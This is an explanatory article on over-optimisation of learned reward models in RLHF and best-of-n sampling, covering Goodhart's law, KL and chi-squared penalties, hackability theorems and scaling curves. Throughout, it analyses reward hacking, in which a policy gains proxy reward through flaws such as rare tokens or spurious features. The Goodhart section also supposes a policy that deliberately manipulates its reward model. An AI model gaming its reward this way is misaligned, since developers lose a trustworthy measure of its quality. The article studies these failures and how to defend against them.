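# Over-optimisation of learned reward models under search pressure

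## How preference comparisons become a reward to optimise

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. After its first training on a very large body of text, developers train it further to make its answers useful, which requires a way to score them. Arithmetic answers are easy to score, but nobody can write a formula for most of what people want from an answer, such as tact or a sensible amount of detail. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as the reason for collecting preferences. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its output as the score. Over-optimisation occurs when they push that score so hard that it keeps rising while the quality it should track levels off or gets worse.

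The policy is the language model that researchers train or sample from. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying things and receiving rewards.

### From a label to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, use an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. In the example, a person asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The record contains only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. GPT-4's answer is more current, longer and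 more careful in tone, and the label does not show which of these qualities led to the preference.

Labels of this kind are cheap compared with the alternative, since most people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. But to get from choices to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

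P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives GPT-4's answer a score of 2 and Flan's a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that GPT-4's answer will be preferred in 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of comparisons. The prediction is 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2, and 95% for a gap of 3.

The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and comparing two reward models requires first shifting their scores to a common zero.

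The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that labels are noisy. When two answers' scores differ by 1, about one comparison in four goes to the lower-scoring answer, even if the scores are exactly right. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the formula to draw 300,000 labels from scores they already had, and about a third of the labels favoured the lower-scoring answer. A bigger worry is that the formula assumes a single scale for all labellers. Labellers differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu and colleagues warn that fitting one r to all of them can bias the estimate.

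To fit the scores, developers minimise the logistic loss. For one labelled pair it is

loss = log(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner)))

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the labeller actually made. If the winner already scores 1 higher, the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are equal it is 0.69, and if the winner scores 1 lower it is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters in small steps to bring down the average loss over all the pairs. The push on a pair's score gap is equal to the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong outcome (0.27 when the winner is 1 ahead, 0.73 when it is 1 behind), so the pairs it ranks badly do most of the teaching.

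The reward model is usually a language model. Developers take a pretrained one and replace the output layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that returns one number. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the new layer would compute this score from the network's internal summary of the prompt and answer, a list of 4,096 numbers. If developers trained only the new layer, training would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the lists for the two answers being compared. In practice they train the whole network, which lets it pick up subtler features of good answers as well as subtler accidental patterns in the data.

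### Two ways to use the score

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on good answers that people have written, then train a reward model on comparisons, and then optimise. In this last stage the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Then the cycle repeats with the altered policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy, was the usual algorithm in the early large systems. The quantity to maximise is typically

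average reward − τ × (KL divergence from the starting policy)

where the second term penalises drift away from the fine-tuned model and τ sets its weight. This problem has an exact solution that PPO only approximates: multiply the starting probability of every answer by exp(r/τ), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With τ at 1, an answer that scores one point above another gains a factor of 2.7 against it. With τ at 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. (Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, uses the same solution to fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. A score is still there, implicit in how far the policy has raised or lowered each answer's probability.)

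Best-of-n samples n answers to a prompt, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. It works with almost any model and doesn't change the policy, but it has to generate n answers every time someone asks a question. Still, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that on WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites.

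The number n controls search pressure, meaning how strongly a procedure selects for a high score. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent setting, so researchers normally use KL divergence, which applies to both methods. It is the average log ratio of an output's probability under the optimised policy to its probability under the starting policy, taken over outputs drawn from the optimised policy. It is zero if the policy has not changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. OpenAI notes that if a procedure keeps sampling until an output falls in some acceptable set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that one sample falls in the set. Accepting only the top 5% of outputs therefore gives a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3 nats.

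For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

and it takes only a few lines to derive. Rank all possible outputs by score on a scale u from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale, while the highest of n samples has density n·u^(n−1). That density is the ratio of new probability to old, so the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the highest of n samples the average of log u is −1/n, and the formula follows.

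| n | KL divergence (nats) | Same KL as accepting only the top |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 in 1.9 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1 in 6 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1 in 24 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1 in 370 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 22,000 |

Going from 16 samples to 1,000 takes more than sixty times the compute and adds only about 4 nats of KL divergence. Best-of-n therefore applies fairly little optimisation pressure, and applying more generally means using reinforcement learning.

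For some years, many papers used the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large n is, selection can at most return the good output every time, so the KL divergence from the original model cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps rising with n. It is close to exact when every individual output is so improbable that n samples almost never contain a repeat. Long prose answers usually meet this condition, but yes-or-no answers do not.

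KL divergence works well for comparing two runs of the same method, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton advise against using it to compare different methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to make it worse. A policy can drift a long way in respects that don't affect the reward, and it can also change its behaviour a great deal through a small, well-aimed shift.

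### Proxy reward, gold reward and Goodhart's law

The proxy reward is the score that a procedure optimises, and it stands in for what the developers want. Testing how well it does so requires a second measure that nobody optimises, called the gold reward. Human labels are too expensive to serve as the gold reward when an experiment needs many thousands of them, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters as gold, used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They could then optimise against a proxy and measure the gold reward at every point. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

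The design is a good way to measure how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels. Its one large omission is that it cannot measure how far those labels depart from what people want, because the experiment defines the labeller as right.

Economists knew of such departures long before reward models existed. Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later, and Lambert traces it to a 1996 essay by K. Hoskin. With reward models the breakdown is typically gradual. In a medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, gold reward peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined while the proxy reward kept rising to 72%.

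### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

A model overfits when it memorises its training examples and then does worse on new ones of the same kind. The standard check is to test it on examples held back from training. An over-optimised policy can pass this check because it has become better at earning proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but proxy reward no longer tracks usefulness. Lambert concludes in *Lecture 9* that the problem is one of measurement, not generalisation.

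A reward model learns from pairs of outputs sampled from an earlier policy, and its held-out pairs come from the same source. Optimisation then moves the policy towards outputs that were rare or missing in those pairs, and Liu and colleagues point out that accuracy on the old distribution does not guarantee accuracy on the new one. One known example is a policy that repeats rare tokens because an accident of reward-model training gave them high scores. Hardly any held-out pair would contain such an answer, so a reward model could rank ordinary answers very well and still have this flaw. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through such a flaw instead of through better work.

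Held-out accuracy tells a developer quite a lot about how a reward model will perform under light selection, but less about how it will perform in reinforcement learning. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a test in which a reward model mostly has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores on this test correlated at 0.87 with results on other tasks when the same models chose the best of 16 samples. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, all those scoring between about 50 and 68 on the test produced similarly good policies, except that some high scorers helped little when their training had started from a different model than the policy's. Even a slight mismatch could have this effect. The policy was a version of Tulu 3 and the mismatched reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, both of which descend from the same Llama base model.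 Malik and colleagues call accuracy necessary but not sufficient. They reported the best checkpoint from each run, so their result doesn't measure over-optimisation, but it does show that a ranking of reward models on fixed answers may not carry over to training.

Even when selection is light, a judge's overall correlation with reference labels can overstate how well it chooses between answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested a language model as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, but choosing answers by those scores achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, whereas best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts,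 the correlation was 0.27, and the judge's coarse scale left two thirds of the pairs tied.

### Where the comparisons and rewards come from

The mathematics allows votes, which are direct judgements between two outputs, to come from people or from another language model, which can supply them at much lower cost. A revision yields a comparison without a vote, on the assumption that the edited draft is better than the original (a constructed comparison). The amount of change between an output and its finished version, the revision distance, can also serve as a score. Tests give a reward for passing executable checks, such as unit tests for code. This reward is also a proxy, since Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) note in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that unit tests are inherently incomplete. Self-evaluation computes the reward from the policy's own judgements, its confidence, or the agreement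 among several of its answers, so it needs no outside labeller or test.

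## Why picking the highest score also picks the reward model's errors

An answer's proxy reward is its gold reward plus an error, which is how much the reward model overrates or underrates the answer. An answer can score high because it is good or because it is ordinary but greatly overrated, and picking the highest score favours both kinds. This may only exaggerate the improvement, or it may make the output worse, depending on how large the errors get and which answers have them.

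### Errors unrelated to quality

In the simplest case, the errors are pure noise. Let X be the gold reward of a random answer to some prompt and Z the reward model's error on it, where X and Z are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy reward X + Z then has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 raises the proxy reward by an average of 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.5.

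Only half of that gain is real. X and Z have the same distribution, so on average they contribute equally to a high total, and the chosen answer has an expected gold reward of 1.25 and an expected error of 1.25. With unequal variances, the expected gold reward of an answer whose proxy reward is u is

E[X | X + Z = u] = u × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction is a shrinkage factor, the slope of the regression line that predicts gold reward from proxy reward. This slope is the covariance of X with X + Z, which equals Var(X), divided by the variance of X + Z. If the errors have four times the variance of the gold reward, the factor is 1/5, and best-of-16 raises the proxy reward by 3.9 but the gold reward by only 0.8.

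More selection still helps here, although gold reward rises less than proxy reward. The factor is always positive, so a higher score always means a higher expected gold reward. With equal variances, going from 16 samples to 1,000 raises the expected proxy reward from 2.5 to 4.6 and the expected gold reward from 1.25 to 2.3. Independent, normally distributed errors therefore cannot make gold reward peak and then decline.

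The assumption that a reward model errs independently on each answer is weak, because its errors come from features it has learned to reward, such as length or a confident tone. Bad answers may have more of these features than good ones.

### A rare flaw

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which the errors do depend on quality. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt. The proxy reward is 0.6 times an answer's true value plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, which correlated with good ratings in the preference data but has no value in itself.

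| Answer | Probability | True value | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This proxy looks excellent on the model's ordinary output. Its correlation with true value is 0.88, and it scores the better answer higher in 92% of random pairs of different answers. It misranks only the pairs that contain C, and C is rare.

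Best-of-n returns C if any of the n samples is C, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It returns B only if every sample is B, which happens with probability 0.49ⁿ. Otherwise it returns A. Gans applies the example only to reinforcement learning; the best-of-n figures below are a new calculation from the same numbers.

| n | Chance of returning C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
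|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A few samples are enough to remove most of B, and true value rises. After n = 4 almost no B is left, and extra samples mainly make C more likely to appear. From n = 19 the selected answer is worse on average than a single unselected one, though the proxy reward rises throughout. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same problem. Under the exact solution, expected true value falls from 0.86 when the penalty weight τ is 0.03 to 0.78 when it is 0.01 and 0.55 when it is 0.005. As τ approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on C, as Gans derives.

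This example differs from pure noise in how the average gold reward changes with the proxy score. With independent normal errors, the average rises in a straight line. Here it is 0.6 at a proxy score of 0.48, 0.9 at 0.62 and 0.4 at 0.64. More selection helps while the average keeps rising with the score, but it can do harm once selection reaches scores where the average falls.

The rarer an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model, the more samples best-of-n needs to find it. An answer with a probability of 2% has an even chance of appearing within 35 samples, but one with a probability of one in a million needs almost 700,000. Best-of-n at ordinary settings would probably never find the rarer answer. Reinforcement learning might, because each update changes the policy that generates the next batch of answers, so an answer that was very rare at first can gradually become common.

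This example plausibly applies to language models. It requires only that some answers score well for a bad reason and were too rare in the comparisons for training to correct their scores. A prompt has so many possible answers that some very likely meet both conditions. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the same kind of rise and fall in trained reward models.

### The four forms of Goodhart's law

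*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure and a goal diverge under optimisation. In the regressional form, named after regression to the mean, the measure differs from the goal by independent noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable, since selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its errors.

Answer C illustrates the extremal form, in which selection reaches a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the measure was a simplification that worked well enough over the observed range, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or because the relation itself changes at a boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example of the second case is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings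 no longer predict damage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and warns that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply. Reward models are vulnerable to extremal failure because optimisation moves the policy away from the outputs used to train them.

The causal form involves intervening directly on a feature that correlates with quality, which can break the correlation. Suppose that informative answers tend to be long, and that a reward model has learned to reward length for that reason. Gao and colleagues use this example and expect the results to look much like regressional failure, but the outcome depends on the optimisation method. Among the answers that an unchanged policy writes, the longer ones are more informative on average, so best-of-n gains something by picking them. Reinforcement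 learning can change the policy so that it pads its answers, which adds length but no information.

In the adversarial form, another agent with its own aims acts on the measure. The standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly apocryphal, is that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Here, the equivalent would be a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model. In 2022 Gao and colleagues judged the models in their experiments too weak for this, and warned that their fitted curves might break down for more capable ones. That judgement can't be carried over to current models. Ordinary reward hacking doesn't require an adversary, because training makes high-scoring answers more probable whatever the reason for the score. But a policy that deliberately manipulated its reward model might also seek out flaws that random sampling would almost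 never reach.

### When a KL penalty is not enough

The usual defence against over-optimisation is the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy close to outputs that the reward model scores accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the penalty works depends on the tails of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

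Their central theorem is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy achieves an average proxy reward as high as one likes at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof builds such a policy by making extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above x is 1/x³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. Raise that to 1% of answers, and the average score goes up by more than 10, because 1% of answers now contribute at least 1,000 each. The KL divergence is roughly

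0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000000001) ≈ 0.16 nats

and a small correction for the other 99% of answers brings it to 0.15, less than best-of-2. Now aim at scores above 100,000 and raise their frequency to 1 in 10,000. The average still goes up by more than 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.002 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ, either version of the manoeuvre costs about 10 nats, so a KL penalty would discourage both.

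If the gold reward has a light tail, a policy this close to the starting one must also have nearly the same gold reward. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while true quality barely changes, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem holds even if errors depend on quality. It assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the reward depends only on the finished text, and standard language-model training meets both conditions.

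However, the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would increase proxy reward and KL divergence together, in which case quality might improve too. They are less optimistic about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed target. Once a few extreme scores dominate the average, the policy loses little proxy reward by sacrificing quality to make those scores more extreme, so they expect gold reward to end up near its starting level.

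Heavy-tailed errors also affect plain selection. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of the gold reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the expected gold reward of the answers kept returns to the average for unselected answers. This is because when the errors have a much heavier tail, a very high proxy reward is almost certainly due to a large error rather than a high gold reward. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

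So errors that are independent of answer quality can make gold reward rise and then fall if their tails are heavy enough, but they cannot push it below its starting value. When every answer is equally likely to receive a given error, a better answer is more likely to clear any given score threshold, so any rule that favours higher scores favours better answers at least slightly. If optimisation leaves a policy worse than it started, as in the example with answer C, the errors must depend on quality.

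Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one called Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify, but random strings poorly represent a policy's output. They also ran an adversarial search for high-scoring strings. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is very little for that much divergence. These results are decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, although the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. They are weaker evidence about newer reward models, or about rewards such as trading profits, which are known to have heavy tails.

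Light tails come with a good guarantee on paper. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then gradually removing the KL penalty raises gold reward without limit. Yet Gao and colleagues watched gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that independence fails, and they show that an obvious weaker assumption won't do. Let gold reward be standard normal, and let the reward model be exactly right except on middling answers, those with a gold reward between −1 and 1, where its errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 2. This proxy is unbiased at every level of quality. Very high scores nevertheless come almost entirely from middling answers with lucky errors, since truly excellent answers are rarer than large errors. Expected gold reward therefore stops near 1 however strict the selection. (Kwa and colleagues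 give the limit as 0, but selection favours the top of the middling range, so it should be 1. Their point survives.)

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A developer might hope for a proxy with which none of this can happen. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when one exists. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

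J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

and unhackable if there is no such pair. With an unhackable proxy, no increase in expected proxy reward could ever come with a decrease in expected true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms earns more proxy reward than another while being worth less. Small changes in the rooms' values can also matter. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable, but it becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

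These proxies are safe only if the robot follows a fixed plan. If it can act at random, the proxy for attic and bedroom fails. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected true reward of 0.5. One that always cleans just the kitchen has a lower proxy reward, 0, but a higher true reward, 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include all small variations of some randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every available policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so unless two such sums rank all policies identically, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. The result holds even if we consider only policies that score nearly as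 high as possible on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. But for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, some nontrivial unhackable proxy exists.

Language models generate text by random sampling, so the negative result is the relevant one. It does not strictly apply, because a network with a limited number of parameters cannot represent every possible policy. But similar reasoning works for parameters. Unless proxy reward and true reward increase fastest in exactly the same direction, some small parameter update improves one and worsens the other. No reward model trained on noisy comparisons will match the true reward that exactly, so such an update will exist.

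The theorem does not show whether training would ever take the harmful step, because the definition counts any pair of policies that the proxy misranks, however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. They advise limiting either the optimisation or the set of policies, and checking the resulting policy before deploying it.

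### Proxies that work under the starting policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less demanding definition of a good proxy, which requires only a positive correlation with true reward over the starting policy's behaviour. This reflects how people choose proxies, which is by whether they track what people want in the behaviour they have seen or imagined. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the starting policy. In one of the paper's simulations, self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true goal is short journey times and the proxy is average speed, and the two go together under normal driving. The optimised cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves quickly while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

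The example with answer C fits this definition because correlation under the starting policy is 0.88 and full optimisation reduces true value from 0.74 to 0.4. However, the definition excludes some cases of over-optimisation. At n = 16, true value has fallen well below its peak but is still above its starting level, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not count this case as hacking.

Their definition also yields a guarantee. Measure the gains in gold and proxy reward in standard deviations under the starting policy, and let ρ be the correlation between the two rewards there. Then

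gold gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, taken over the optimised policy's outputs, minus 1. In the three-answer example, the bound guarantees a true value of at least 0.82 for best-of-4, where the actual figure is 0.84. For best-of-100 it guarantees only 0.44, which is below the starting value and so offers no protection.

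A reward model that predicts preferences well on ordinary outputs should satisfy the correlation requirement, but the guarantee soon fails as n grows. For best-of-n with long, varied answers, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or roughly n/2, while the proxy gain grows far more slowly. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.88, the guarantee fails between n = 32 and n = 64. At 0.27, the correlation that Landesberg's judge had within prompts, it already fails at n = 4. Selection may still help beyond those points, but correlation alone no longer guarantees it.

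Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that training should penalise chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence, because it increases much more when rare outputs become more likely. Always returning answer C has a KL divergence of 3.9 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 49. The heavy-tailed manoeuvre has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. They tested both penalties on a language model, with a large reward model as gold and a smaller one as proxy. The starting policy had a gold reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the variation among the five KL runs, so this experiment strongly supports using a penalty but only weakly supports choosing chi-squared over KL.

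## How true quality rises and falls as optimisation increases

Theory explains why gold reward can rise and then fall, but not where the peak occurs or how high it is for a real reward model. Gao and colleagues measured both in 2022, and many later studies borrow their design. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues asked how much higher the peak gets when the reward model is trained on more comparisons.

### The shape of the curve

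Gao and colleagues used the setting of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow written instructions. Their usual policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human-written answers. The 6-billion-parameter gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as the winner, so the labels contained no noise. After training the proxies, the researchers shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled gold reward to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

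They optimised against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO. Averaged over many prompts, gold reward followed a simple formula for each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

where R is gold reward and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. In the best-of-n formula, a is the initial slope and b sets how strongly the curve bends down. The square root is a natural choice because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change to the policy. Proxy reward also turned out to rise roughly in a straight line with d, at least at higher KL.

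The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a / (2b)

and its height is a²/(4b). The way down mirrors the way up. Gold reward is back at its starting value at d = a/b, which is twice the distance but four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

and its height is b times that distance. Gold reward returns to its starting value at d = exp(a/b), or about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

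Made-up coefficients illustrate this. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, and loses its whole gain only at 16 nats, or 24 million samples. Lowering b by a fifth, to 0.2, moves the peak to about 6 nats. In reinforcement learning, the peak is more sensitive to b, because b is inside an exponent. With a = 1, lowering b by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4, moves the peak from 7 nats to 20. If the formula is right, a modest improvement in the proxy can allow a lot more training.

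The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted results Gao and colleagues had not yet seen. They chose it using results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. They fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it against the later part, but they had already seen the later data when they chose its form. The formula also can't be right close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for proxy reward, which is unfortunate because developers can watch it throughout training.

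Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, both a and b changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and b fell as proxies grew. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fit every proxy size, and only b changed. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to extremal failure, so they interpret its decline as a steady gain in robustness on unfamiliar answers.

The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion one, since it started from a higher gold reward, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Despite being more capable, the larger policy did not exploit the proxy's flaws sooner, although two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

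### What a KL penalty added

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but not the gold reward. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, much like stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

If this result holds more widely, a penalised run that beats an unpenalised one shows little about the penalty itself, unless the researchers also tried stopping the unpenalised run at its peak. The penalty is still useful to developers who can't measure gold reward and so don't know when to stop, because it at least limits how far a run will drift if left going too long.

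PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows drift from the starting policy. In these experiments, that limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, and Gao and colleagues say they do not know why.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when compared at equal proxy reward than at equal KL divergence. For the same proxy reward, reinforcement learning at first gained less gold reward than best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak.

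### How much more data raises the peak

Gao and colleagues' proxies hardly learned anything from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only from 0.693, the value for pure guessing, to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons reduced it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655, so the proxies were limited by the number of different comparisons rather than the number of training steps. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data always helped, but a and b followed no clean pattern as the dataset grew.

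Aouad and colleagues propose one. They imagine a large collection of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers suitable. A policy sees M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and then picks an answer while staying within a KL divergence of K from a starting policy that knows nothing about rewards. They prove that its average gain in gold reward satisfies

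gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain once by the KL budget and once by the data, and the smaller bound applies.

The budget argument uses a standard inequality, which holds for any quantity f:

average of f under the new policy ≤ KL + log(average of eᶠ under the old policy)

Let f be t times the amount by which the chosen answer's reward exceeds the mean. The old policy chooses blindly, so its rewards are normal and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. The inequality becomes

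gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

for any positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A policy thus needs four times the KL divergence to double the most it could gain. This is also the best-of-n formula with b = 0 and a = 1.41σ, so it limits how steep the early rise can be.

In the data argument, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Rewards are independent, so the comparisons give no information about any other answer, and choosing another answer gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than the best of about 2pM random draws. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N), and replacing N with 1 + 2pM gives the bound σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where the extra 1 allows for choosing an answer outside the data. The bound would hold even if the data gave the exact reward of every compared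 answer and not just the winner of each pair.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to the upper bound. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers uses up the M comparisons and gives a full ranking. A policy that chooses by this ranking achieves a gain given by the same formula, with p√(2M) in place of 1 + 2pM. Since the logarithm of √M is half that of M, the guaranteed gain for large datasets and budgets is within a factor of about 1.4 of the upper bound. They conclude that a developer should let the KL budget grow in proportion to log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

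That advice is hard to turn into a number, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. The proof also leaves out a reward model's main function, which is to generalise from the answers in its training data to new ones. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for that. Their theory also predicts no decline in gold reward, because their proxy is the exact average reward given the data. For such a proxy, expected gold reward equals expected proxy reward however hard the policy optimises. So the theory concerns the height of the peak, and the fall after it comes from reward models that are not the ideal summary of their data.

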